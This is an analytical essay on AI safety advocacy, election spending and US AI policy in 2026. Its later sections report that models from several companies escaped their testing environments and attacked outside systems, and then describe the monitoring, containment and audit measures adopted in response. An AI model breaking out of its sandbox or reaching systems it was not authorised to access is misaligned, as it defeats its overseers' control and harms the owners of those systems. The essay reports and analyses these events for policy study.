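Counting how many experts name a channel doesn't measure how well it works. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and showing them a list of channels may have prompted some answers. The interviewees could see what companies did more easily than what officials would have decided without them. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, and the study looked only at companies, so it did not cover RAND's own influence on policy. The low figure for donations is also out of date, because the industry's largest AI election fund did not exist until eighteen months after the interviews.

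### A small field with few advocates

The AI safety community is small compared with the industry it wants to change. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked its growth, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in everything else, including policy. A single frontier company employs more people than that. Only some of the 500 try to persuade governments, and Leicht's *The Flood* counts only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations in Washington.

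*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that the United States has about 3.6 AI safety researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe estimates at least three to one. He and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie have both led organisations that do advocacy, so they have a reason to see a shortage of it. The two jobs also overlap, and a count by job title would probably not include a researcher like RAND's Jeff Alstott, who drafted text for the White House, among the advocates.

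Green-Lowe's Center for AI Policy was one of the few groups that asked Congress for strong rules on the grounds that AI could cause a catastrophe. Its model law would have required a licence to develop the most advanced AI. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and ran eight briefings. Three offices accepted its changes to draft bills, one of which gave a safety office more power. It also endorsed about a dozen bills and proposed smaller measures on whistleblowers and cybersecurity. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Its former staff are unsure how much difference it made, because they spent most of their time building relationships they expected to use later.

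As the centre was running out of money, Green-Lowe argued for funding advocacy in a series of essays, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He says that an executive who releases a model too early gets much of the profit, while other people bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. Researchers already understand this problem, he argues, and only political pressure can fix it. Good proposals don't spread by themselves, he adds, because the average congressional staffer may have only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, and most governance research is too abstract for that staffer to use. He thinks the ratio of researchers to advocates is backwards, because an organisation normally puts more people on the work that achieves its goal, in this case advocacy, than on the work that supports it, in this case research.

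He also rejects the idea that advocates should wait until they know more. He thinks some policies are clearly better than nothing, such as requiring a company to get a second opinion from an auditor, insurer or regulator before it releases a model that cost a billion dollars.

By one estimate, advocacy gets less than 3 percent of the money spent on AI safety, and funders probably have several reasons for their caution. A failed campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan cause or leave the country with a bad law, while a failed research project usually wastes only its budget. Funders have also been unsure which policies to push for. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote that there was no consensus even on whether speeding up AI development was good or bad, though in 2023 he published a list of policies he tentatively supported. Some funders fear that a weak group will use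 up officials' time and patience, leaving less for a better one. The US tax system also discourages funding advocacy, since donors can't deduct gifts to nonprofits that mainly lobby, and many foundations can't easily fund them.

The centre also hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lost two members of its founding team early. Its closure is therefore weak evidence that funders reject advocacy in general.

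Green-Lowe is most persuasive about proposals that nobody in Congress has read, since lawmakers can't adopt an idea they haven't heard of. He is less persuasive about how much additional advocacy would achieve. Hundreds of meetings did not produce a federal law, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that most campaigns for policy change in Washington fail, whatever their budget. More advocates would improve the odds of success, but neither he nor the funders can say by how much.

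### How a super PAC works

Since Green-Lowe wrote, far more money has become available for politics, most of it through super PACs. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, but they can't give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Super PACs resulted from court decisions in 2010, most importantly the Supreme Court's ruling in *Citizens United v. FEC*.

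An investor who wants to spend $1 million helping a candidate for Congress in 2026 can give the candidate's campaign only $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election. She can give the whole million to a super PAC, which can spend it on advertisements for the candidate or against a rival, as long as it doesn't plan them with the campaign. The super PAC has to disclose her name, but if she gives to a nonprofit that passes the money to the super PAC, voters may see only the nonprofit's name.

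Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and similar nonprofits before the 2026 midterm elections. The group, which wants stricter limits on money in politics, argues that the donors are copying the cryptocurrency industry, whose main super PAC, Fairshake, became known in 2024 for helping to end the careers of politicians it opposed.

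Two networks dominate AI election spending. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Such groups also aim to punish lawmakers who push for state AI rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

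The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

This gift made the AI safety community less outmatched, but also more dependent on a company it wants regulated. Opponents can present Public First as one AI company's election fund. Anthropic's interests can also conflict with those of safety advocates, as they did over the company's leaked draft bill.

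AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. The cryptocurrency industry spent more than twice as much, $170.5 million, according to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* puts all spending by outside groups on House and Senate races at $3.69 billion, so AI money made up about 2 percent. But in a single primary, a few million dollars can pay for most of the advertising that voters see.

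### Alex Bores's race for Congress

The two networks had their biggest fight in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary to succeed retiring congressman Jerry Nadler. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to enter Congress. In November 2025, Leading the Future had named Bores its first target.

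Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Leicht puts the spending for Bores at $19 million, which may include other groups. Even on the lower figure, Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one.

Some of Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts for immigration enforcement, rather than for wanting to regulate AI companies. This was the more useful message against a candidate in a Democratic primary. Bores used the attacks in his own campaign, telling voters that AI billionaires were trying to stop him.

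Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the State Assembly who had once worked for Nadler. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety.

People disagree about what the result means. Leading the Future's target, Bores, lost, which might deter other state legislators from writing AI bills. But Leicht notes that Lasher had been the presumptive nominee from the start. If so, Bores would probably have lost even without the $8.1 million Leading the Future spent. The group also did not get an opponent of AI regulation into Congress.

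Some AI safety advocates think the attacks helped Bores by making him nationally known. They say he lost by about four percentage points when people had expected him to lose by ten to fifteen. They may be right, but the $15 million Public First spent to answer the attacks could explain a late gain just as well, and nobody can separate the two effects.

Another defence of Public First's spending is that if the group had stayed out and Bores had lost badly, Leading the Future might have gained a reputation like Fairshake's for being able to end any campaign its donors disliked. On this view, the money was partly meant to reassure other candidates that they would have help if the industry attacked them. Writing an AI safety law brought Bores $8 million of attacks and nearly twice as much support, so a legislator watching the race could see it as either a warning or a reassurance.

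The networks also affected politicians who were not in the race. Leicht writes that the spending is frightening policymakers away from the subject, and that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a position on AI. This silence helps Leading the Future more than Public First, because a federal safety law needs members who are willing to vote for it. A super PAC can therefore have influence that doesn't show up in election results, even if all its candidates lose.

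### The November results

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November and that super PACs that favoured faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. The table shows some of the races in which the two networks took sides, based mainly on *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

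| Race | Network's position | Spending | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future backed Darline Graham, Republican | $4.1 million to $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future backed Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in her primary | $509,000 | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First opposed Gabe Evans, Republican | $600,000 | Evans lost |
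| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First backed Rhett Marques, Republican, in his primary | $960,000 | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First backed Pete Ricketts, Republican, in his primary | $263,000 | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina than on any other competitive race in the general election. The Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called Graham "Data Center Darline", won. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Stan reports that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

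The results are weaker evidence for Public First than this suggests. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, in a year when Democrats generally did well. Evans was a Republican in a competitive seat, so he might have lost even if Public First had not spent its $600,000. Voters who dislike data centres may care more about electricity bills than about losing control of AI. But the results show that the industry's money could not protect its candidates from an unfavourable year.

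A super PAC's success rate can also mislead. Fairshake's spokesman told reporters that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated safe races from competitive ones. Fairshake's side won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its money went to losers. Spending a little on a sure winner may buy gratitude, but it doesn't change who sits in Congress. Leading the Future also put most of its general election spending, about $10 million in total, into safe seats.

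Even some people on the industry's side had doubts before the vote. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that month that AI super PACs were changing their tactics because of a backlash in both parties. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and it can frighten legislators without persuading voters to like AI.

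### The money still to come

The safety side may soon have much more to spend. Many employees of frontier companies worry about AI risk and own shares that are becoming easy to sell as their companies go public. In *The Flood*, written before Anthropic's shares began trading, Leicht expected some of these employees to put large sums into politics and warned that their money could do harm.

He fears that the money will all go through the few organisations ready to take it. A few groups with the same donors and the same message are easy for opponents to describe and to raise money against. Opponents can also cancel out these groups' spending without matching it. His main example is the Bores race, but it is not a strong one. If Lasher was always going to win, Leading the Future didn't overcome Public First's larger spending with its own smaller sum.

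His better example is the Great American AI Act, a nearly 300-page discussion draft that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented in 2026. It would have turned the strongest state laws on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and given the government's AI testing centre more money. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

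Prominent safety groups rejected the draft because of that last part. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht doubts the bill would have passed anyway, but he thinks other politicians who care about AI safety will now be afraid to propose their own compromise.

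The groups expected to get a better deal later as public concern grew. Few of their allies from the 2025 fight over preemption would have traded state laws for rules on catastrophic risk, so the groups might have lost that coalition if they had accepted the draft.

Leicht wants donors to build many separate organisations that can talk to different kinds of politician. For example, a Republican who worries about national security might listen to a group without Democratic roots, while a left-wing populist would want one with no ties to AI companies. He accepts that these groups would sometimes fight each other, but thinks that is better than relying entirely on one untested strategy.

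Defenders of a single, well-funded network reply that Democrats will lead on technology regulation, and that no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child safety groups and public opinion all at once. They argue that splitting the money would only weaken its effect. Leicht answers that once a group has persuaded some politicians to care and given them a message that works, extra money achieves little.

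Leicht's plan would not make it clearer to voters who was paying, because money from the same few employers would be harder to trace through twenty organisations than through two. Many of the donors would still own shares in the companies that Congress was deciding how to regulate. Leicht admits that he dislikes the ethics of this, but he thinks the money will come regardless. He thinks new groups need to start hiring and testing their messages before it arrives to be ready for the 2028 presidential primaries.

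## What incidents changed that advocacy had not

Some people in Washington doubt that lobbying can move Congress before something goes badly wrong. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, told the Associated Press in September 2026. AI had already caused several such moments that year, so 2026 is a good test of the idea.

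### Policy windows and warning shots

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known theory of how a crisis leads to new policy. He built on a 1972 model by Cohen, March and Olsen, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers exist separately in an organisation and meet partly by chance. They described "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts.

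In Kingdon's theory, three things go on in government at the same time and largely independently. Officials take notice of some problems and overlook others. Specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them. Political conditions change as elections bring in new people and the public mood shifts. A policy window opens when an urgent problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Someone then has to persuade officials that the proposal solves the problem they have just noticed. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs.

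Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that proposals often have to exist in advance because attention tends to move to another problem before anyone can work out a solution. Many opportunities to change policy arise, but most pass before anyone uses them.

The theory is easier to apply in hindsight than to test. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) reports criticism that researchers define the theory's main concepts differently. Anyone can explain a failed bill afterwards by saying one of the three conditions was missing. The theory is still a useful reminder that a frightening event supplies only one of those conditions, the problem.

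People in the AI safety community call a smaller disaster that might alert people to the danger of AI a "warning shot". Holly Elmore of PauseAI's US branch thinks that hoping for one is callous and mistaken. Elmore (2025) argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that an event changes someone's mind only if it provides evidence that the person already believes would show AI to be dangerous, the person recognises it quickly, and it points to an obvious next step.

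To show how this could go wrong, she imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest, and some have started to argue about end-of-life care instead. Her own example of a successful warning was ChatGPT. She knew enough linguistics to be shocked that a computer could talk so well, and within months she had left her job and founded PauseAI US.

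*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), which favours halting the development of more capable AI, adds that a warning shot succeeds only if people blame AI for the event and turn against its development. It fails if they buy more AI for protection instead. The covid pandemic killed at least 15 million people, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prevent another pandemic.

Sceptics may not change their minds even after a large disaster. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study that asked sceptics about a series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They said their estimate of the risk would rise only from 0.10 to 0.25 percent. But they were predicting their own reactions, and people who lived through such a disaster might react more strongly. Officials can also act against a danger without believing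 that it threatens human survival.

### Mythos and the banks

The first big event of 2026 came in April, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model extremely good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave it only to selected banks and other institutions, which began repairing their systems. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about the model, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). The Fed itself then went at least three months without access.

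Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that banks feared an outage that would stop them from sending money, and that warnings about threats to payment systems helped get Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent involved.

Elmore's conditions help explain why officials' attention stayed on cyberattacks. A Treasury secretary already knows what an attack on the payment system would mean. Anthropic had said publicly what its model could do, so nobody had to work out whether AI was involved. The obvious next step was to repair the software. Officials learned little from this about loss of control, because they were worrying about what attackers would do with the model. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie saw the same limit in his own meetings and thinks CeSIA reacted too slowly.

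The news also made Mythos more attractive, because a bank that fears AI-assisted hackers wants the best AI to find its weaknesses first. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicts that most cyberattacks will prompt this response, and quotes Anthropic's 2025 argument that the abilities attackers misuse also make its models crucial for defence.

Mythos changed American policy. President Trump abandoned an order on model testing on 21 May but had signed one by 2 June, so the lobbying against it delayed it by less than two weeks. The order lets companies give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes this as a sharp change of position. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order concerns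 the models most capable of cyberattacks, and that the government cannot use it to approve or block a release.

Safety researchers had wanted governments to test models before release since at least 2023. The American and British institutes had been doing this since 2024, so Trump's staff had a working procedure to copy. This fits Kingdon's theory well, although frightened bankers created the political opening, and no AI safety group had organised them.

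Within days the government went much further and placed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic said it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). About a week later Trump had reconsidered his view that Anthropic was a security threat and said it had "behaved very responsibly", according to PYMNTS's *White House Says Anthropic No Longer Security Threat* (2026).

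Safety advocates had spent years asking for a way to stop a dangerous model, and it turned out the administration already had one. But the public could not see what standard a model had to meet, and in October the administration still had not published its framework for frontier models. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the result as de facto licensing and notes that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered. Critics had feared in 2023 that the AI safety community would persuade Congress to license AI. If Conner is right, an administration whose allies had attacked licensing introduced something similar in private and without a vote.

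### OpenAI stops and restarts

Over the following months, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their testing environments and reached or attacked outside systems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These incidents were closer than Mythos to what the AI safety community had feared, because the companies had not authorised their models to enter those systems. The companies also disclosed the incidents, which removed most doubt about the cause.

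The AI incidents disrupted few people's lives, which probably limited their effect on voters. By comparison, when a ransomware attack halted the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, American drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became directly involved. Earlier attacks on Ukraine's power grid were technically more sophisticated, but they cut supplies for only a few hours and made little impression outside the security profession.

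OpenAI responded most directly. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the barriers around them. Staff can order a job to stop, and a central system then cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. The rules also include the new safety cases and staged reviews.

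Earlier that year, OpenAI executives had turned down employees who asked for better monitoring of tests. Within weeks, the attacks led to changes that months of internal warnings had not. Safety researchers still influenced what OpenAI did next. They had argued for several years that AI companies should adopt safety cases, which some countries already required for nuclear plants and oil rigs. Disconnecting a model from the internet is a more obvious precaution, and OpenAI would probably have thought of it without the researchers.

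The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly a seventh of the six months that the Future of Life Institute's open letter had requested in 2023. The first covered only part of OpenAI's training. OpenAI stopped to repair its own systems and then continue, whereas the letter's signatories wanted time for the whole field to agree on safety rules.

### Washington uses the powers it has

Trump had dismissed the calls for oversight that company heads made in September. Many members of Congress wanted to act but doubted they could. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed out that Congress had not managed to pass a budget and asked why anyone expected it to deal with AI.

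Congress can move fast in a crisis. ABC News recalled that Republican presidents and congressional Democrats worked together during the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. But both times, voters were already losing jobs, savings or relatives, and politicians expected blame within weeks if they did nothing. Politicians who did nothing after the AI incidents faced no comparable punishment.

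Agencies that needed no new law acted sooner. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began an investigation that summer. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

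The FTC is using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. Companies' published safety promises may matter because the FTC can compare them with what the companies did. The people who persuaded companies to publish these promises may therefore have helped the FTC without planning to. But this power is poorly suited to the problem, since a careless company that had promised nothing would be harder to accuse of deception.

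The incidents may also have helped diplomacy. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

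Part of this repeated a 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The channel for incidents looks more like a response to the events of 2026. Safety advocates had long called for the two countries to talk, but no public evidence shows that their requests prompted either government to act.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump had lunch at the White House with AI executives, several members of his Cabinet and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House. The guests included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Roll Call. Of the guests it named, Amodei was the only one with roots in the AI safety community.

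That day six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Amodei, Huang and Zuckerberg signed for their companies, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Amazon did not sign, even though Bezos was at the lunch. Sam Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference. Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that while Altman was speaking, *The New York Times* published its report on the employees whose warnings OpenAI had ignored.

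The companies agreed on four layers of control. The table lists them alongside the deadlines that the companies and a White House task force set in December, as Stan reported, and the closest earlier proposal or practice for each.

| Layer | Deadline | Earlier proposal or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and stop it from hacking outside systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Safety frameworks, which companies have published since 2023 |
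| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 | Internal audit, long normal in banks |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Yearly audits in SB 1047 and in a draft of SB 53 |
| An independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, created in 2024 |

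The first layer covers cyber, biological and chemical risks during training and use. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. They accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense.

No one is responsible for enforcing the accord, and a company that breaks it faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". When reporters asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." The companies had just promised to let outsiders examine their models, but Trump said this was very hard to do because the models were so complex (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). If someone misused a model, he expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch them. He did not mention the FTC, which was already investigating. Vice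 President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The accord added little for signatories Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which had already accepted outside evaluation under the EU's code of practice. Meta had not, so the accord may change more there.

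### Warner's bill

Earlier that day, Warner had asked the Senate to pass a bill with mandatory rules. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. It would also have required developers of frontier models to write safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

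Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, who was negotiating his own bill on catastrophic risks, objected. He said Congress must not legislate on AI hastily and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. His objection stopped the request without a vote, so the outcome does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

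Warner said he had pared the bill down as far as possible, and its reporting rule was weaker than California's. It would have given companies 30 days to report incidents, while California gives them 15 for most incidents. The bill was much stronger on standards because it would have let officials set technical requirements for models, which neither California nor New York does. It would also have made early access compulsory, while Trump's June order left it voluntary.

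Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who co-sponsored the bill, doubted that companies about to sell shares to the public in record amounts would put safety ahead of profit. Republicans disagreed among themselves. That same day, Josh Hawley of Missouri argued for mandatory testing, and he planned a bill to make AI companies liable for harm. Thom Tillis of North Carolina saw the White House meeting as a way to start the process and thought it might lead to a certification scheme like those for quality management.

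### A first step or a substitute for law

Supporters of the accord think companies can adopt good practices faster than Congress can write them into law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation, but notes that it leaves questions open. Sacks went further and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Amodei and Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

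Critics see it as a way to avoid regulation. Common Dreams' "As Dangerous As It Is Absurd" (2026) collected some of the angriest reactions. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the danger.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises a narrower criticism by asking who will check that the auditors are competent and independent. Her firm sells accredited audits of AI and would gain business if only accredited auditors counted, but her question is fair. The companies have also set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep its December promise by signing a contract and still learn nothing about its models for months.

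The voluntary commitments of 2023 partly support the view that the accord is a first step. The Center for AI Safety, in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, strongly supported them and hoped they would lead to binding rules. Biden's officials were already working on regulation, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Biden signed his executive order about three months after the first companies made the commitments. In 2026, however, President Trump opposed new regulation. The Democrats who won control of Congress in November could pass a stronger bill, but he could veto it.

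The companies have done some of what they promised. Anthropic and OpenAI brought outside evaluators into their operations in October and November, before the deadline, although Amodei had promised this before the accord. The December deadlines also show that the White House kept paying attention to the accord after the signing, whereas in 2023 it had set up no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

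### Where the adopted proposals came from

Decision-makers can act without a crisis. Biden signed his order, the EU passed its AI Act and California passed SB 53 before AI models had attacked anyone during testing. ChatGPT helped bring about those rules by surprising people, without causing a disaster. A crisis may also not be enough, since Congress passed no safety law after the attacks in 2026.

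The incidents had the fastest effect where one person or agency could act alone. OpenAI could stop its own training, the FTC could send subpoenas, and the president could sign an order or invite executives to lunch. Legislation needed both chambers of Congress and the president to agree, and after the attacks they still disagreed over state laws, China and who should judge a model.

Earlier advocacy and research supplied several of the proposals leaders adopted, such as testing before release and outside evaluators. METR had spent years learning how to examine frontier models. Without such work, the accord might have contained only internal controls, because the companies would have had few evaluators to hire. The earlier work therefore mattered, although people came to want the proposals because of an event that advocates did not cause.

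Leaders left out the proposals that would have burdened companies most. The accord contains no licensing requirement, no liability for harm and no limit on the speed of development. In July, company employees had asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown, but those tools did not yet exist. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had arrived before the proposal was ready. Proposals can also become outdated before they are adopted. Johnson said that advances in AI had made the recommendations of an earlier House task force obsolete, and that there was still no consensus.

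Laws passed before an incident can be useful after it. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped bring a class action against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Duball reports that the lawsuit accuses the company of breaking California's law against computer intrusion. The plaintiffs cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying that its models acted autonomously. SB 53 may therefore matter in this case even though the attack fell below its reporting threshold.

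### Aviation and nuclear power

Crashes led to stricter aviation rules, as people who expect to wait for a disaster often point out, but the United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under a 1926 law that the young industry itself had wanted. The industry thought passengers would not trust flying without federal standards. AI executives made a similar request in September 2026, but the president did not want new rules.

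Even the clearest case of a crash leading to reform involved preparation. In February 1956, President Eisenhower appointed an adviser to study how to manage crowded airspace. That June, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. The adviser proposed an independent aviation agency in 1957, and Congress created it in 1958, after more collisions. Elmore's conditions were much easier to meet in this case than they are for AI, because the public could see the wreckage and knew what had caused the deaths.

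Nuclear power had strict rules before it had a serious commercial accident. The American government had developed the technology in secret and controlled the fuel. When Congress let private companies run reactors in 1954, it required them to get a licence. In 1974 it created a separate safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led the commission to demand better training and emergency plans. The commission also expanded its existing programme of stationing inspectors at power plants.

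Private companies developed AI and the government has had to seek control afterwards, as happened with early aviation but not with nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share lessons from accidents, knowing that a regulator could shut a plant down if this self-policing failed. The six companies that signed the accord have similarly promised to check themselves, but no American regulator has a comparable legal duty to oversee them.
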